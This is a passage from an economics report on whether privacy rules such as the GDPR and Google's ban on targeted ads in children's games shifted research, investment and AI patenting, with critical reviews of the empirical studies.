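Because the industry knew far more about engines than about clean technology in 2005, this path dependence made it hard for clean technology to catch up. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge overtook the stock of engine knowledge only well after 2030. With a permanent 10 percent price increase, this still happened after 2030. A 40 percent increase brought it forward to 2020.

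When Aghion and colleagues reran the simulation with accumulated knowledge frozen at its 2005 level, so that new research could not build on itself, the same 40 percent increase had much less effect. Path dependence hinders a policy at the start, when a company's expertise is in engines, and helps it once the company has built up expertise in the alternative.

More recent work suggests that the people doing the research are part of the reason. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2025) followed individual inventors in electricity generation instead of companies. Very few of them patented both clean and dirty technologies. In the 2023 draft, they estimated that clean patenting would increase by about a third if the price of natural gas rose by the cost of the harm from its carbon emissions. Most of the increase would come from inventors who already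 worked on clean technology, and newcomers would account for a smaller share of it than they usually do of clean patents.

A company's patents can shift from one technology to another even when few of its inventors switch fields, because specialists in the favoured field become more productive and those in the other field patent less. If AI researchers were as specialised, a rule that made tracking data expensive would mainly help people who already worked on alternatives, and the supply of such people would limit how far research could shift. But AI researchers share many methods, so they may find it easier to switch than engine designers would.

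### Preserving a product or replacing it

British mills kept making cotton cloth but used a different kind of cotton. Car companies did more work on vehicles that use little or no petrol. Only the carmakers' response resembles steering, because it changed the kind of product being developed.

An industry is likely to keep making the same product when a substitute input can do nearly the same job and has only a few specific problems. Indian cotton competed with the lower and middle grades of American cotton, and three kinds of machine dealt with most of its faults. Mills could alter equipment they already owned. A company that predicts purchases is in a similar position if it loses tracking data but has plenty of first-party data. The first-party records may be patchier and harder to work with, but they cover the same behaviour, and the company already has most of the software it needs.

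Replacement is more likely when the existing machine cannot run on anything else and a rival machine satisfies the same customers without the expensive input. A petrol engine cannot run on electricity, but most drivers care more about getting somewhere than about what powers the car. Page analysis could be a similar rival to purchase prediction. The policy must also avoid burdening the rival. Electricity prices pushed research in the opposite direction from petrol prices, so a tax on both would have changed its direction less. A rule that covers only tracking data leaves page analysis unrestricted, but it will redirect research only if companies cannot simply find other records about the same people.

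Using less of the input falls between the two, and how much it achieves depends on how many good ideas for saving it remain. The patents Popp studied declined while energy was still getting more expensive. If data-saving techniques also run into diminishing returns, a rule that at first changes only how predictions are made could later make other capabilities more attractive to build.

The boundary between preserving and replacing is not always clear. A hybrid car has both a petrol engine and an electric motor. When Aghion and colleagues moved hybrids from the clean category to the grey one, the estimated effect of fuel prices on clean patents fell by a third and was no longer statistically significant, though the gap between the clean and grey estimates widened slightly. A system that combines page analysis with a customer's past purchases would be just as hard to classify.

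The contrast also comes partly from what each study counted. Hanlon's main comparison leaves out machinery for flax, the raw material of linen, so it could not detect a move from cotton to another fabric. Aghion and colleagues leave out biofuels, which would let drivers keep their engines and change only the fuel, much like the change the mills made. A study of privacy rules could mislead in either direction. If it counts only new techniques for predicting purchases, it will find that work on prediction continued. If it counts only work on alternatives, it may report that research moved away from prediction, even though companies were also rebuilding their old predictions from other data.

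## How firms changed their data use, research and investment after privacy laws

Personal data, unlike cotton or petrol, rarely has a market price, so economists have had to infer how much the GDPR raised the cost of data from what companies did after it took effect in May 2018. They have also studied research budgets, sales of new products and venture funding. Most of this evidence concerns how much research companies do, and very little of it shows what kind of research they do.

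### Less storage and less computing

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses records from 2015 to 2021 from a large cloud provider, a company that rents out storage and computing over the internet. The records show how many gigabytes each customer stored and how much computing it bought each month. The main comparison is between about 16,000 firms that had used only European data centres before the GDPR and about 16,000 that had used only American ones, adjusting for differences in industry and earlier cloud use. It ends in March 2020 to exclude the pandemic.

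Data storage and computing use followed parallel trends at European and American firms until the GDPR applied. By the second year, European firms stored about 23 percent less data than American firms, relative to the earlier pattern, and used about 14 percent less computing. (These percentages are converted from logarithmic differences of 0.26 and 0.15.) European firms may have added data more slowly rather than deleting any.

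Demirer and colleagues found similar falls among firms that used only this provider and among start-ups, which rarely own servers. This suggests that firms did not simply move their data to another provider or to their own servers. Storage prices also did not diverge between the two regions. Firms also computed less, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only deleted records they never used.

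Among firms that bought both services, data per unit of computing fell by 13 percent. This report classes that as a change of method, but the evidence is fragile. When Demirer and colleagues did not control for firms' earlier cloud use, the fall was only 5 percent and hard to distinguish from zero. The records also don't show what firms used the data for. A firm that abandoned a model of customer behaviour would look the same as one that stopped keeping old payroll files, so the study cannot detect a change of purpose or ability.

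### From the cost of data to the cost of a product

Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily firms replace data with computing from differences in cloud prices between data centres and over time. Because firms may choose data centres for their prices, they predicted what each firm would pay from the list prices at the centres it had used ten months earlier. When data became 10 percent more expensive relative to computing, firms used only 3 to 4 percent less data per unit of computing. The elasticity of substitution is 0.44 in software, 0.41 in services and 0.32 in manufacturing. At all three values, theory predicts that scarcity encourages data-saving research. These estimates describe how firms adjust their cloud use with existing techniques. They count every gigabyte as alike, so they don't measure how well first-party data replaces tracking data.

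Demirer and colleagues used the elasticity to estimate how much the price of data would have had to rise to explain the change in European firms' mix of data and computing after 2018, beyond the trend among American firms. The estimated rise was 22 percent on average, 29 percent for the smallest firms and 14 percent for the largest.

This increase has a much smaller effect on the cost of the final product. Data makes up only 23 percent of what firms spend on data and computing combined, which Demirer and colleagues call "information", so the cost of information rose by just 3.9 percent on average. Without substitution, it would have risen by 4.2 percent. Information is in turn a small part of the cost of running a business, as the table shows.

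| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data, second year | −25% | −18% | −40% |
| Computing, second year | −15% | −10% | −32% |
| Rise in the cost of data | 28% | 20% | 15% |
| Rise in the cost of information | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Information as a share of spending | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The bottom row adds up to about €18 billion a year across the three industries in Europe, excluding fixed costs such as employing a data protection officer.

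Making data 22 percent more expensive should not redirect much research. In the two-input model, with an elasticity of 0.4, it raises the profit from data-saving inventions by about 13 percent relative to computing-saving ones, which gives firms a modest reason to change methods. They have less reason to change which capabilities they build. In the earlier advertising example, the same increase in the price of tracking data raises the profit from research on page analysis only from 40 to 43 percent of the profit from research on prediction. If data-saving patents responded as weakly as energy-saving ones did in Popp's study, their share would rise from 5 percent to less than 5.1 percent in the short run.

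These are averages, and some firms behaved as if the cost of data had doubled. The study also excludes multinationals, including the largest advertising and AI companies. Judging by the pattern among firms of different sizes, their costs probably rose by less than the average, but excluding them is an important limitation because they do much of the research on behavioural prediction.

### Is a price rise the right description?

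In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 literature review, Martin and von Grafenstein reject the 22 percent figure. They see no reason why the GDPR should make storage more expensive relative to computing, since it regulates data processing, which includes computing. Demirer and colleagues had already argued that if the law raised both costs, their method would capture only the difference between the two increases, and the true burden would be larger.

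The reviewers also find it implausible that manufacturers cut back most, since software and services firms handle more personal data. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers gave up data more readily because they needed it less or had poorer systems for managing it.

A more serious objection is that American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while European investment stagnated. That boom could have opened a gap in cloud use between American and European firms without any privacy law, and researchers comparing the two would wrongly attribute the gap to the GDPR. But an AI boom would probably have raised American firms' computing more than their storage, and the gap is larger in storage.

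Higher data costs can explain why firms' mix of data and computing changed, but they cannot explain most of the drop in computing. Given the estimated cost increases and the elasticities that Demirer and colleagues use to work out production costs, software firms should have cut their computing by only 1 or 2 percent for the same output, and services and manufacturing firms should hardly have changed theirs. Computing actually fell by 15 percent in software, 10 percent in services and 32 percent in manufacturing.

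Some of the rest may be due to the American boom, and some to legal uncertainty and the impression that the law forbids things, which Martin and von Grafenstein believe are the main obstacles to data use in Europe. A manager who thinks a project is illegal will cancel it even if it would be very profitable. If that happens often, the GDPR could redirect more research than a 22 percent price rise suggests, but the direction would depend on which projects worry lawyers.

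### Smaller innovations in Germany

Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, studied what companies sold, using a survey that follows the same German firms from year to year, with answers from 6,190 firms between 2011 and 2020. They grouped firms by whether they said in the 2019 survey that data protection rules had affected their innovation, because every firm in Germany must obey the GDPR and there were no exempt firms to compare. About 32 percent of firms said the rules had hindered their innovation and 4 percent said the rules had helped. The rest formed the comparison group, which the researchers weighted to resemble the affected firms in size, age, industry and earlier innovation.

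At affected firms, the share of sales from products that were new to the firm but already on the market, which Blind and colleagues call incremental innovations, rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from radical innovations, which were new to the market, fell by 0.9 points, a large drop given that they made up only about 2 percent of these firms' sales. Sales from all new products and savings from new processes did not change detectably. The move away from radical innovation was concentrated in very small firms, young firms, services and knowledge-intensive industries.

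Blind and colleagues think the GDPR made firms reorganise their data, which revealed ways to improve existing products but used up resources they needed for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that a firm that rebuilds a product to comply may report it as an innovation, although customers get nothing more for their money. This would explain why even firms that called the GDPR an obstacle sold more incremental innovations.

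The evidence for a decline in radical innovation is weaker than the headline result suggests. When Blind and colleagues separated the decision to innovate from the sales that followed, affected firms were no less likely to launch a radical product. Among firms that launched one, its share of sales fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. The grouping of firms may also be biased, because a manager whose ambitious project has just failed may be more inclined to blame data protection rules.

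By this measure, firms innovated as much as before, but their innovations were less novel. The survey doesn't record what the innovations were for or what they could do, so it can't show whether the direction of innovation changed. For example, it treats a new fraud detector and a new system for predicting purchases identically. Blind and colleagues note that AI accounted for almost a fifth of German sales from radical innovations in 2018. They say scarcer training data may have held some of these products back, but they had no direct evidence of this.

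Other German surveys found more negative effects, though their figures differ. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, 52 percent of the companies that the industry association Bitkom questioned in 2024 said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. The research institute ZEW, which runs the innovation survey, put the figure at 24 percent for firms in the information sector that year. Martin and von Grafenstein also discuss a contrasting study by Cao and Kretschmer, which found that large American financial companies with more business in Europe invested more in AI after 2018, perhaps because complying with the GDPR had forced them to put their data in order. But the study covers only eleven companies, all of them rich and able to do much of their work under American law.

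### Less venture money from America

Young companies often depend on venture capital, which investors provide in exchange for a share of the business. Over the past decade, annual venture investment has averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Because venture capital is scarcer in Europe, founders there rely partly on American investors.

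Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, found that technology ventures in the EU did worse after the law than ventures in the United States. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's summary of this and related work, the EU had 22 to 25 percent fewer deals a month than American trends would predict, and the average deal was up to a third smaller. Total venture investment in the EU still grew until 2021, so these losses are relative to faster growth elsewhere.

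The follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, covers 2014 to 2019 and traces the decline to American investors. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that their EU investment fell 13 percent. American investors withdrew most from newer ventures and ventures that work with data. When they did invest, they more often joined a group led by a European investor. A revised version of the paper by Jin, Leccese and colleagues reports that Americans also became less likely to lead a group or invest alone. Ventures may therefore have lost experienced advisers as well as money.

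Funding is an input to research, so this is mainly evidence about how much research gets done. The larger loss for data-related ventures is the closest these studies come to showing a change of direction, but that category could include a firm that reads medical scans as well as one that targets advertisements. The investors also turned to ventures closer to home. If an American fund turns down a company in Berlin that predicts shopping habits and backs a similar one in Boston, the law has changed where the research is done but not what it is about.

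### Drug research, which few people wanted to discourage

Koski (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, estimates that four years after strict privacy laws took effect, pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms subject to them spent 39 percent less on research and development than they otherwise would have. Clinical trials use patients' medical records, which the GDPR protects more strictly than shopping histories. People who want less research on profiling consumers seldom object to these trials.

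The study follows 390 of the world's largest research spenders in these industries from 2013 to 2023. Koski counted a firm as affected if it was headquartered in the EU or a neighbouring country that applies the GDPR, in Britain, or in Japan or South Korea, which later adopted similar laws. The comparison firms were headquartered in countries without such a law, and 90 percent were American. Koski matched the two groups on staff, sales and profits in 2015.

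Spending did not change clearly in the year a law took effect or in the next two years. It was 24 percent lower in the third year and 39 percent lower in the fourth (margin of error about 20 to 53 percent). Spending fell by 63 percent at firms without foreign affiliates and by 27 percent at multinationals. Koski explains this difference by arguing that multinationals can move sensitive work abroad, though the data do not show where firms did their research. Small and medium-sized firms also cut spending more than large ones.

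For European firms, the third and fourth years were 2021 and 2022. The fourth-year figure depends entirely on European firms, because the Korean and Japanese reforms came too late to have a fourth year in the data. Koski suggests that the delay reflects the *Schrems II* ruling of July 2020, in which the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. But both years fell during the pandemic, and if COVID-19 brought American drug firms more research money than it brought European ones, the difference would appear in the comparison as an effect of privacy law. Koski found no decline among makers of food, drink, cars and general industrial goods, which is evidence against a general European slump, but a boom in American biotechnology would not show up in those industries.

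The choice of firms may also exaggerate the effect. Koski took them from an EU ranking that combines the world's top 2,500 research spenders with the top 1,000 in the EU. An American firm that cuts its research can fall off the global list and out of the data, while a European firm that makes the same cut may stay in through the EU list. The American firms left in the data would then make American research spending look stronger than it was.

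A company's headquarters also only roughly indicate whether it must follow the law. A Danish company can run its trials in Texas. An American company that runs a trial in Spain has to comply with the GDPR, and such cases would make the estimated effect too small.

Industry totals suggest a much smaller change than Koski's estimate of 39 percent. Koski quotes figures from the European industry association showing that pharmaceutical research spending in Europe rose from €27.9 billion in 2010 to €47.0 billion in 2022. Spending in the United States rose faster, so Europe's total fell by about 9 percent relative to America's. These totals count spending by where it takes place and are dominated by large firms, whereas Koski's estimate describes the average firm. Still, the 39 percent estimate is a poor guide to European drug research as a whole.

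A working paper by Kang and Kao, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*, gives better evidence that the GDPR did some harm. They ranked firms by how much research they had done in Europe before the law, which is a closer measure of exposure to it than the location of the head office. The most exposed firms ran about 18 percent fewer Phase II trials, the stage at which researchers first test whether a drug works in a larger group of patients. Trials covered fewer diseases, took longer and were less likely to finish. The effect began immediately, so the pandemic cannot have started it. Firms also formed fewer new partnerships and relied more on existing partners, which shut out young companies.

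Both studies measure how much research was done, although the narrower range of diseases hints that its purpose changed too. Neither shows researchers moving to other medical capabilities that need less patient data.

Martin and von Grafenstein are wary of the wider literature on medical research. They dismiss a study that linked privacy laws to clinical trials leaving Europe, because it ignored the pandemic and grouped EU countries with others that had never adopted the GDPR. They note that the GDPR did not harm research on Finland's medical registries, but a national law on reusing health data did. They still conclude, largely from case reports, that medicine may be among the fields the GDPR has hurt most. In one report, a Scandinavian research group said it had spent more time on compliance than on research.

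Online tracking, by contrast, largely recovered. European websites cut their use of outside web technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, by about 15 percent right after May 2018, but most of that use had returned by the end of the year. Websites could show a consent banner that nudged visitors to agree, and regulators mostly tolerated this. A hospital that wants to share old patient records, however, may be unable to contact the patients, and its lawyers tend to avoid risk.

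The two reviewers disagree about the remedy. Martin, who studies innovation, wants legislators to loosen the rules on collecting and sharing data. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, replies that the GDPR already makes exceptions for research and allows most statistical work without consent, but that institutions are too unsure of the law to rely on these provisions. If von Grafenstein is right, legislators who restrict data to discourage profiling could exempt medicine and still lose some medical research.

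## What AI patents show about the GDPR

A patent application has to describe how an invention works, so it can show which techniques a company is developing. Economists can therefore use patent applications to check whether those techniques changed after the GDPR. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) does this with AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021.

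### Data-intensive and data-saving techniques

Frey and colleagues sorted AI techniques by how much data they need. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the data-intensive group is deep learning, which trains large networks of adjustable numbers on examples. A network usually needs a great many examples because it starts with no information about its task.

The data-saving group contains four techniques. In a rules-based system, people write the instructions, such as "hold any payment above €5,000 to a new recipient", and the system needs no training data. Bayesian methods start with an estimate based on existing knowledge and adjust it as evidence comes in, so they can give useful answers from a few cases. Transfer learning adapts a model trained for one task to another, using a small number of new examples. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones.

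This sorting is sensible but rough. Transfer learning often adapts a deep learning model that another company trained on an enormous dataset, so someone still had to collect that data. Rules-based systems are among the oldest forms of AI, and a company that patents more of them may be keeping an old method rather than inventing a way to use less data.

Another limitation is that the GDPR regulates the use of personal data, however much data a technique needs overall. A deep learning system that finds cracks in photographs of turbine blades may need thousands of images but no personal data. The law places a heavier burden on a rules-based credit check, which belongs to the data-saving group because it needs no training data, but uses sensitive facts about every applicant. Cases like these blur the comparison, so the GDPR may have had a larger effect on techniques that need a lot of *personal*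 data than the study could detect.

### A small shift, mostly in European firms

The GDPR also binds foreign companies that target people in the EU, so Frey and colleagues compared patent applicants by their exposure to EU markets. Koski had grouped drug companies by the location of their head office. After the GDPR, the more exposed applicants filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones than before. EU-based firms accounted for most of the change.

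Secondhand reports give different figures for the size of the effect. *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, a blog post about the paper, reports a rise of 1.6 percentage points in data-saving patents and a fall of 1.5 points in data-intensive ones among EU-based applicants. For all exposed applicants, the changes are about 1 percent "in absolute terms". Martin and von Grafenstein give the figures for EU firms as percentages rather than percentage points. Percentage points are probably right, because the blog post takes its figures from a direct quotation. However, the post wrongly describes deep learning as less data-intensive. Frey and colleagues also found a substantial shift towards data-intensive methods over the 2010s, while the post reports a general move towards AI that needs less data.

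It matters somewhat whether the effect is 1.6 percentage points or 1.6 percent. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI patents and half of them are data-saving. If that share rises by 1.6 percentage points, the company has 16 more data-saving patents, but if their number rises by 1.6 percent, it has only 8 more. For comparison, it would have about 6 more if data became about a fifth more expensive, as Demirer and colleagues estimated, and inventors responded as weakly as they did to energy prices in Popp's study. The effect is small on either reading, and it only slightly offset the worldwide move to deep learning.

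The direction of the change fits the two-input model, which predicts more data-saving research when companies struggle to replace data with computing. But the same change could have happened without a privacy law. Companies in America and China took up deep learning quickly during these years, and if European companies were slower to give up older methods, they would have ended up with relatively more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones.

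The mix of techniques within the data-saving group could help separate the two explanations. If the increase came mainly from synthetic data and transfer learning, it would suggest that companies were trying to manage with fewer records. If it came mainly from rules-based systems, slow adoption of deep learning would be the more likely explanation.

The study covers less than four years after the law took effect, which may be too short to show the long-run direction of research. Energy-saving patents peaked within a few years and then declined, while Koski found the largest drop in drug research in the fourth year. AI has also changed a great deal since 2021. Many companies now build products by adapting another developer's large model, and the study's method of sorting patents might count much of that work as data-saving even if privacy law didn't influence it.

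### Fewer patents and stronger incumbents

The volume of research seems to have fallen as its methods changed. Frey and colleagues found that total AI patenting by EU firms fell by 1.1 percent after 2018, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. Established firms were already filing a growing share of AI patents during the 2010s, and VoxEU's summary of the research, *Redirecting AI* (2025), says the GDPR appears to have strengthened their position.

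A study of voice assistants and similar products, which Martin and von Grafenstein also review, suggests why. It examined the California Consumer Privacy Act, a state law that restricts trade in personal data. A company that already has millions of recordings of its customers' voices doesn't need to buy any. After the law passed, companies with large stores of their own data invested more and had larger gains in customer satisfaction than companies without them.

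This could partly undo the shift towards data-saving methods. Suppose large firms and small firms each file half of all AI patents, and data-saving techniques make up 30 percent of the large firms' patents and 60 percent of the small firms'. The overall share is 45 percent. Now suppose a privacy law raises the data-saving share by 1.6 percentage points in both groups, but also raises the large firms' portion of all patents from 50 to 60 percent. The overall share falls to 43.6 percent, even though it rose within each group, because the large firms, which have the most data, now file more of the patents.

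### Europe's small share of AI patents

Even a much larger change in Europe would have had little effect on AI patenting worldwide. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) counts 220,463 AI patents granted to applicants in China between 2010 and 2023, 80,371 in the United States, 38,054 in South Korea and 36,436 in Japan. Applicants in the EU had 16,689, about 4 percent of the world total. If they switched 1.5 percent of their patents from data-intensive to data-saving methods, they would change about 6 in every 10,000 AI patents worldwide.

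These counts give minor and important patents equal weight. *Owning the Intelligence* finds that later patents cite American ones the most, and that European patents show signs of relatively high quality. China's total also depends heavily on public institutions. According to the paper by Frey and colleagues, quoted in *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, Chinese universities account for 86 percent of university AI patents worldwide, and Chinese government institutions for 54 percent of government ones. The American shares are 3 and 4 percent. Many of the Chinese patents may never lead to a product.

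According to the same post, China leads in data-intensive patents and the United States in data-saving ones. Martin and von Grafenstein confirm that American companies have a wide lead in data-saving patents, and that the increase in Europe hardly reduced it. The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so companies there must have had other reasons to save data. One likely reason is that their computing grew, which in the two-input model has the same effect as a privacy rule.

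### Why other patent studies disagree

Other studies have used patents to examine the GDPR and reached different conclusions. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) found a clear loss of AI patents in Europe. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, found no general suppression of innovation. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, found no significant effect on the number of AI patents or the techniques in them.

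| | Patents counted | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | AI, by technique, 2010–21 | Applicants with more or less exposure to EU markets | Small shift to data-saving methods, fewer AI patents in the EU |
| Yoon and colleagues | AI, at the US patent office, 2000–19 | EU countries and others, before and after 2011 | About 10% fewer |
| Tomić and Dragičević | Computer security and encryption, at the European Patent Office, 2015–22 | EU, United States and rest of the world | No absolute fall, but slower growth in the EU |
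| Rydfors | AI, by subfield, 2011–21 | Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands against Canada and Israel | No significant change |

The studies by Tomić and Dragičević and by Yoon and colleagues hardly contradict each other, because they count different inventions. Tomić and Dragičević tested the GDPR's effect by counting patents on computer security and cryptography. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data, so it should increase demand for such inventions. A change in the number of these patents is some evidence of whether the law created a market for security technology, but very little evidence of whether it held back AI.

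These security patents grew by 23 percent in the EU and 47 percent in the United States between 2015–17 and 2019–22. Tomić and Dragičević emphasise that the European number did not fall, but a law can hold research back even while the total rises, as in the earlier example where European firms added two projects and firms elsewhere added seven.

They also found that the EU did worse after the GDPR than a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had followed the same path before 2018. When they repeated the calculation for eleven other countries as if each had adopted the law, the EU's result ranked only third of the twelve, so it could easily be due to chance.

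When Tomić and Dragičević looked only at what they call high-quality patents, growth was faster in the EU (71 percent) than in the United States (44 percent). To qualify, a patent needed applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. This is a weaker test than the one Aghion and colleagues used for car patents, which required protection in the United States, Europe and Japan. A patent by a German, a Belgian and a Dutch engineer would pass, while an equally good one by three engineers from different American states would not. Faster growth in this group could mean that Europeans were working together across borders more often, rather than producing better inventions.

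Their paper counts AI patents to test the effect of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, rather than the GDPR. The EU had 98 percent more of these patents in 2021 than its 2016–20 average, while the United States had 79 percent more. Since the GDPR already applied for more than half of the earlier period, the comparison can't isolate its effect. Still, if the GDPR had been steadily stifling European AI research, European patents would probably not have grown faster than American ones.

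Tomić and Dragičević attribute only about 2 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, but they measured regulation with an OECD index of product market rules, which is a poor guide to the strictness of privacy law.

Yoon and colleagues studied AI using 559,962 patents from 48 countries. They report that after the GDPR, EU countries produced 10.8 percent fewer AI patents a year than the earlier gap with other countries would predict. That figure is a logarithmic difference, equivalent to a drop of about 10 percent, which is many times the 1.1 percent loss in the study by Frey and colleagues.

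One reason for the difference may be the starting date. Yoon and colleagues date the GDPR's effect from 2011, when EU officials revived plans for privacy reform, arguing that inventors respond to a law before it applies. But in 2011 nobody knew what the law would contain, and the EU did not adopt it until 2016. Deep learning had its breakthrough in 2012, so a gap that opened between Europe and other regions around that time could reflect their different responses to the new technology.

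Yoon and colleagues checked some of this. They found no sign that the two groups were diverging between 2003 and 2010. The loss also appeared when they used 2016 or 2018 as the starting date. It remained when they left out the countries with the most patents, so booms in one or two large countries cannot fully explain it. But a comparison of countries cannot easily separate the effect of the GDPR from that of other changes across the EU in the same decade.

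Their results for national culture are another reason for caution. The estimated loss is much larger in countries that score low on "indulgence", a measure of how freely people pursue enjoyment. For the lowest-scoring countries, Yoon and colleagues report 103 percent fewer patents, which is impossible. Converted correctly, their estimate is 64 percent fewer, still an implausibly large effect for a privacy law that had barely begun to apply. They conclude from such differences that culture affects how inventors respond to the law, but the scores may also stand in for other national differences, such as the strength of a country's software industry.

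Studies also define AI patents differently. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of identifying them and found that the American patent office's method counts 16.6 percent of all US patents as AI. Yoon and colleagues use that office's data, which include AI hardware and other inventions that may need no personal data. They therefore have more AI patents from one office than *Owning the Intelligence* counts worldwide, although the years also differ. Tomić and Dragičević use a much narrower definition, limited to neural networks, machine learning and knowledge-based systems.

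The choice of patent office also affects the results. Companies tend to seek protection first in the markets where they sell. If a European company gave up on the American market and stopped filing there, Yoon and colleagues would record a loss of innovation, even if the company kept inventing and filing in Europe.

Rydfors's thesis comes closest to repeating the test by Frey and colleagues, because it also looks for a shift towards data-saving techniques. It covers only three EU countries, which may be too few to detect a change of one or two percentage points. Israel is also a doubtful comparison, since Yoon and colleagues excluded it for having privacy laws about as strict as the GDPR. If Israeli companies had already adapted to similar rules, the difference between them and European companies would be smaller. Desmet (2025), a master's thesis on the years 2014 to 2020, found that most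 measures of AI innovation in the EU declined after the GDPR, but not by enough to rule out chance.

These studies suggest that the GDPR is unlikely to have caused a large loss of AI patents, but a small loss is plausible. Only Frey and colleagues found a change in technique, and theirs is the broadest study that looked for one.

### A data-saving patent can still predict behaviour

None of these studies sorts AI patents by what the inventions are for. Data intensity describes a method, and the same method can serve different purposes. A streaming company that wants to predict which new subscribers will cancel could train a deep learning model on years of viewing records, or it could use transfer learning to adapt an existing model and predict from the first three films each person watches. Switching to transfer learning would count as a move to data-saving AI, but the company would still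 be predicting behaviour, and could now do so for customers who had only just joined.

Conversely, the data-intensive total can include patents that few people who worry about manipulation would want to stop, such as a hospital supplier's deep learning system for finding tumours. If the GDPR discouraged that patent and encouraged the streaming company's, the figures would show a shift to data-saving methods even though research had moved towards behavioural prediction.

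Dividing patents by industry doesn't solve the problem, because the 76 industries in the study by Frey and colleagues are those of the applicants. A single bank can patent both a system that detects stolen cards and one that predicts which customers will accept a loan.

Researchers could also study whether the GDPR changed what AI patents are for, at least for advertising. The classification system shared by the European and American patent offices has codes for targeted advertising and product recommendations. Researchers could compare the number of AI patents with these codes to the number for other uses, before and after the GDPR, among companies with more and less exposure to the EU. They could then split both sets of patents by how much data the inventions need. If companies were only changing their methods, advertising patents would shift toward inventions that need less data but keep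 their share of all AI patents. If research were moving to other capabilities, that share would fall.

Such a study would still miss a lot. A patent on a better way to train neural networks may not mention advertising, even if an advertising company paid for the work. Companies can also keep their prediction models secret instead of patenting them. Legal changes can distort the count too. In 2014 the US Supreme Court made it harder to patent business methods that run on a computer, which probably affected advertising more than medical imaging. Persuasion would be harder to find than advertising, since a company can patent a chatbot without disclosing whether it will be used to inform people or persuade them. Patent counts also don't measure how well the resulting systems work.

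There is some evidence that the GDPR created one new purpose for research, which was complying with the law. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study that found more research and patenting on compliance technology, but no change in the total number of new patents. They also trace a new compliance software industry directly to the GDPR, though much of it developed in America. This resembles the market-size effect, because the law gave inventors new customers. But compliance technology doesn't necessarily replace behavioural prediction. Software that tracks consent, for example, makes it easier for a company to keep profiling the people who have given it.

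## What app developers did when tracking was restricted

Many app developers never file a patent, but app stores show what they sell. An app's public page lists its price, its latest update and, on iPhones, the kinds of data it collects. Economists have used these pages, along with records of the software inside each app, to study the effects of the GDPR, ATT, and a Google ban on targeted advertising in children's games.

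### Apps that disappeared after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) follows 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and attributes the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR. In the quarters after the law took effect, developers released half as many new apps as before.

Most of the apps that left had few users, so their customers lost little. The loss from apps that developers never released is harder to estimate. Janßen and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which app will become a hit, so a law that halves the number of attempts also roughly halves the number of hits. Using an economic model, they estimate the long-run loss at about a third of the benefit people get from apps. If developers can recognise their weaker ideas, they would drop those first and the loss would be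 smaller.

The number of exits is also disputed. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, object that the study has no comparison group and probably overestimates the effect. The GDPR applied to Google's and Apple's stores at the same time, so neither shows what would have happened without it. Google also removes apps that break its rules, and these look the same in the data as apps whose developers gave up.

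Researchers agree less about whether the remaining apps changed. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that European apps became less intrusive. But *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) found only limited changes in how many apps contained other companies' trackers, with a few large companies still doing most of the tracking.

### Children's games: effort moved to where targeting was legal

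Google's ban is easier to study because it covered only some games. In May 2019 Google announced that, from September, apps for children under 13 could no longer show targeted advertisements or collect data that identified the child. *Ban Targeted Advertising?* (Kircher and Foerderer, 2023) compares games rated for ages 10 and up, which had to comply, with games rated for 13 and up, which did not. It matches 2,917 games in each group on genre, popularity, age and other features, and follows them from June 2018 to March 2020.

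The measure of development work was the number of feature updates, meaning updates whose release notes contained words such as "new" or "added". Before the ban, a game had a 4.8 percent chance of getting one in a given month. The ban lowered that by 0.8 percentage points, or about a sixth. Affected games were also 11 percent more likely to leave the store. In a smaller comparison of 396 developers, those with affected games became 36 percent less likely to release a new game in a given month.

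Kircher and Foerderer had no revenue data, but they found indirect evidence that developers cut back because they lost advertising money. Feature updates fell by 29 percent among games that had collected device identities or locations, the data advertisers pay most for. Among games that had collected neither, the drop was too small to distinguish from zero. Young developers and those with only children's games cut back the most. The top tenth of games by rating or number of reviews got more updates than before, perhaps because they could earn money in other ways or because weaker rivals had left.

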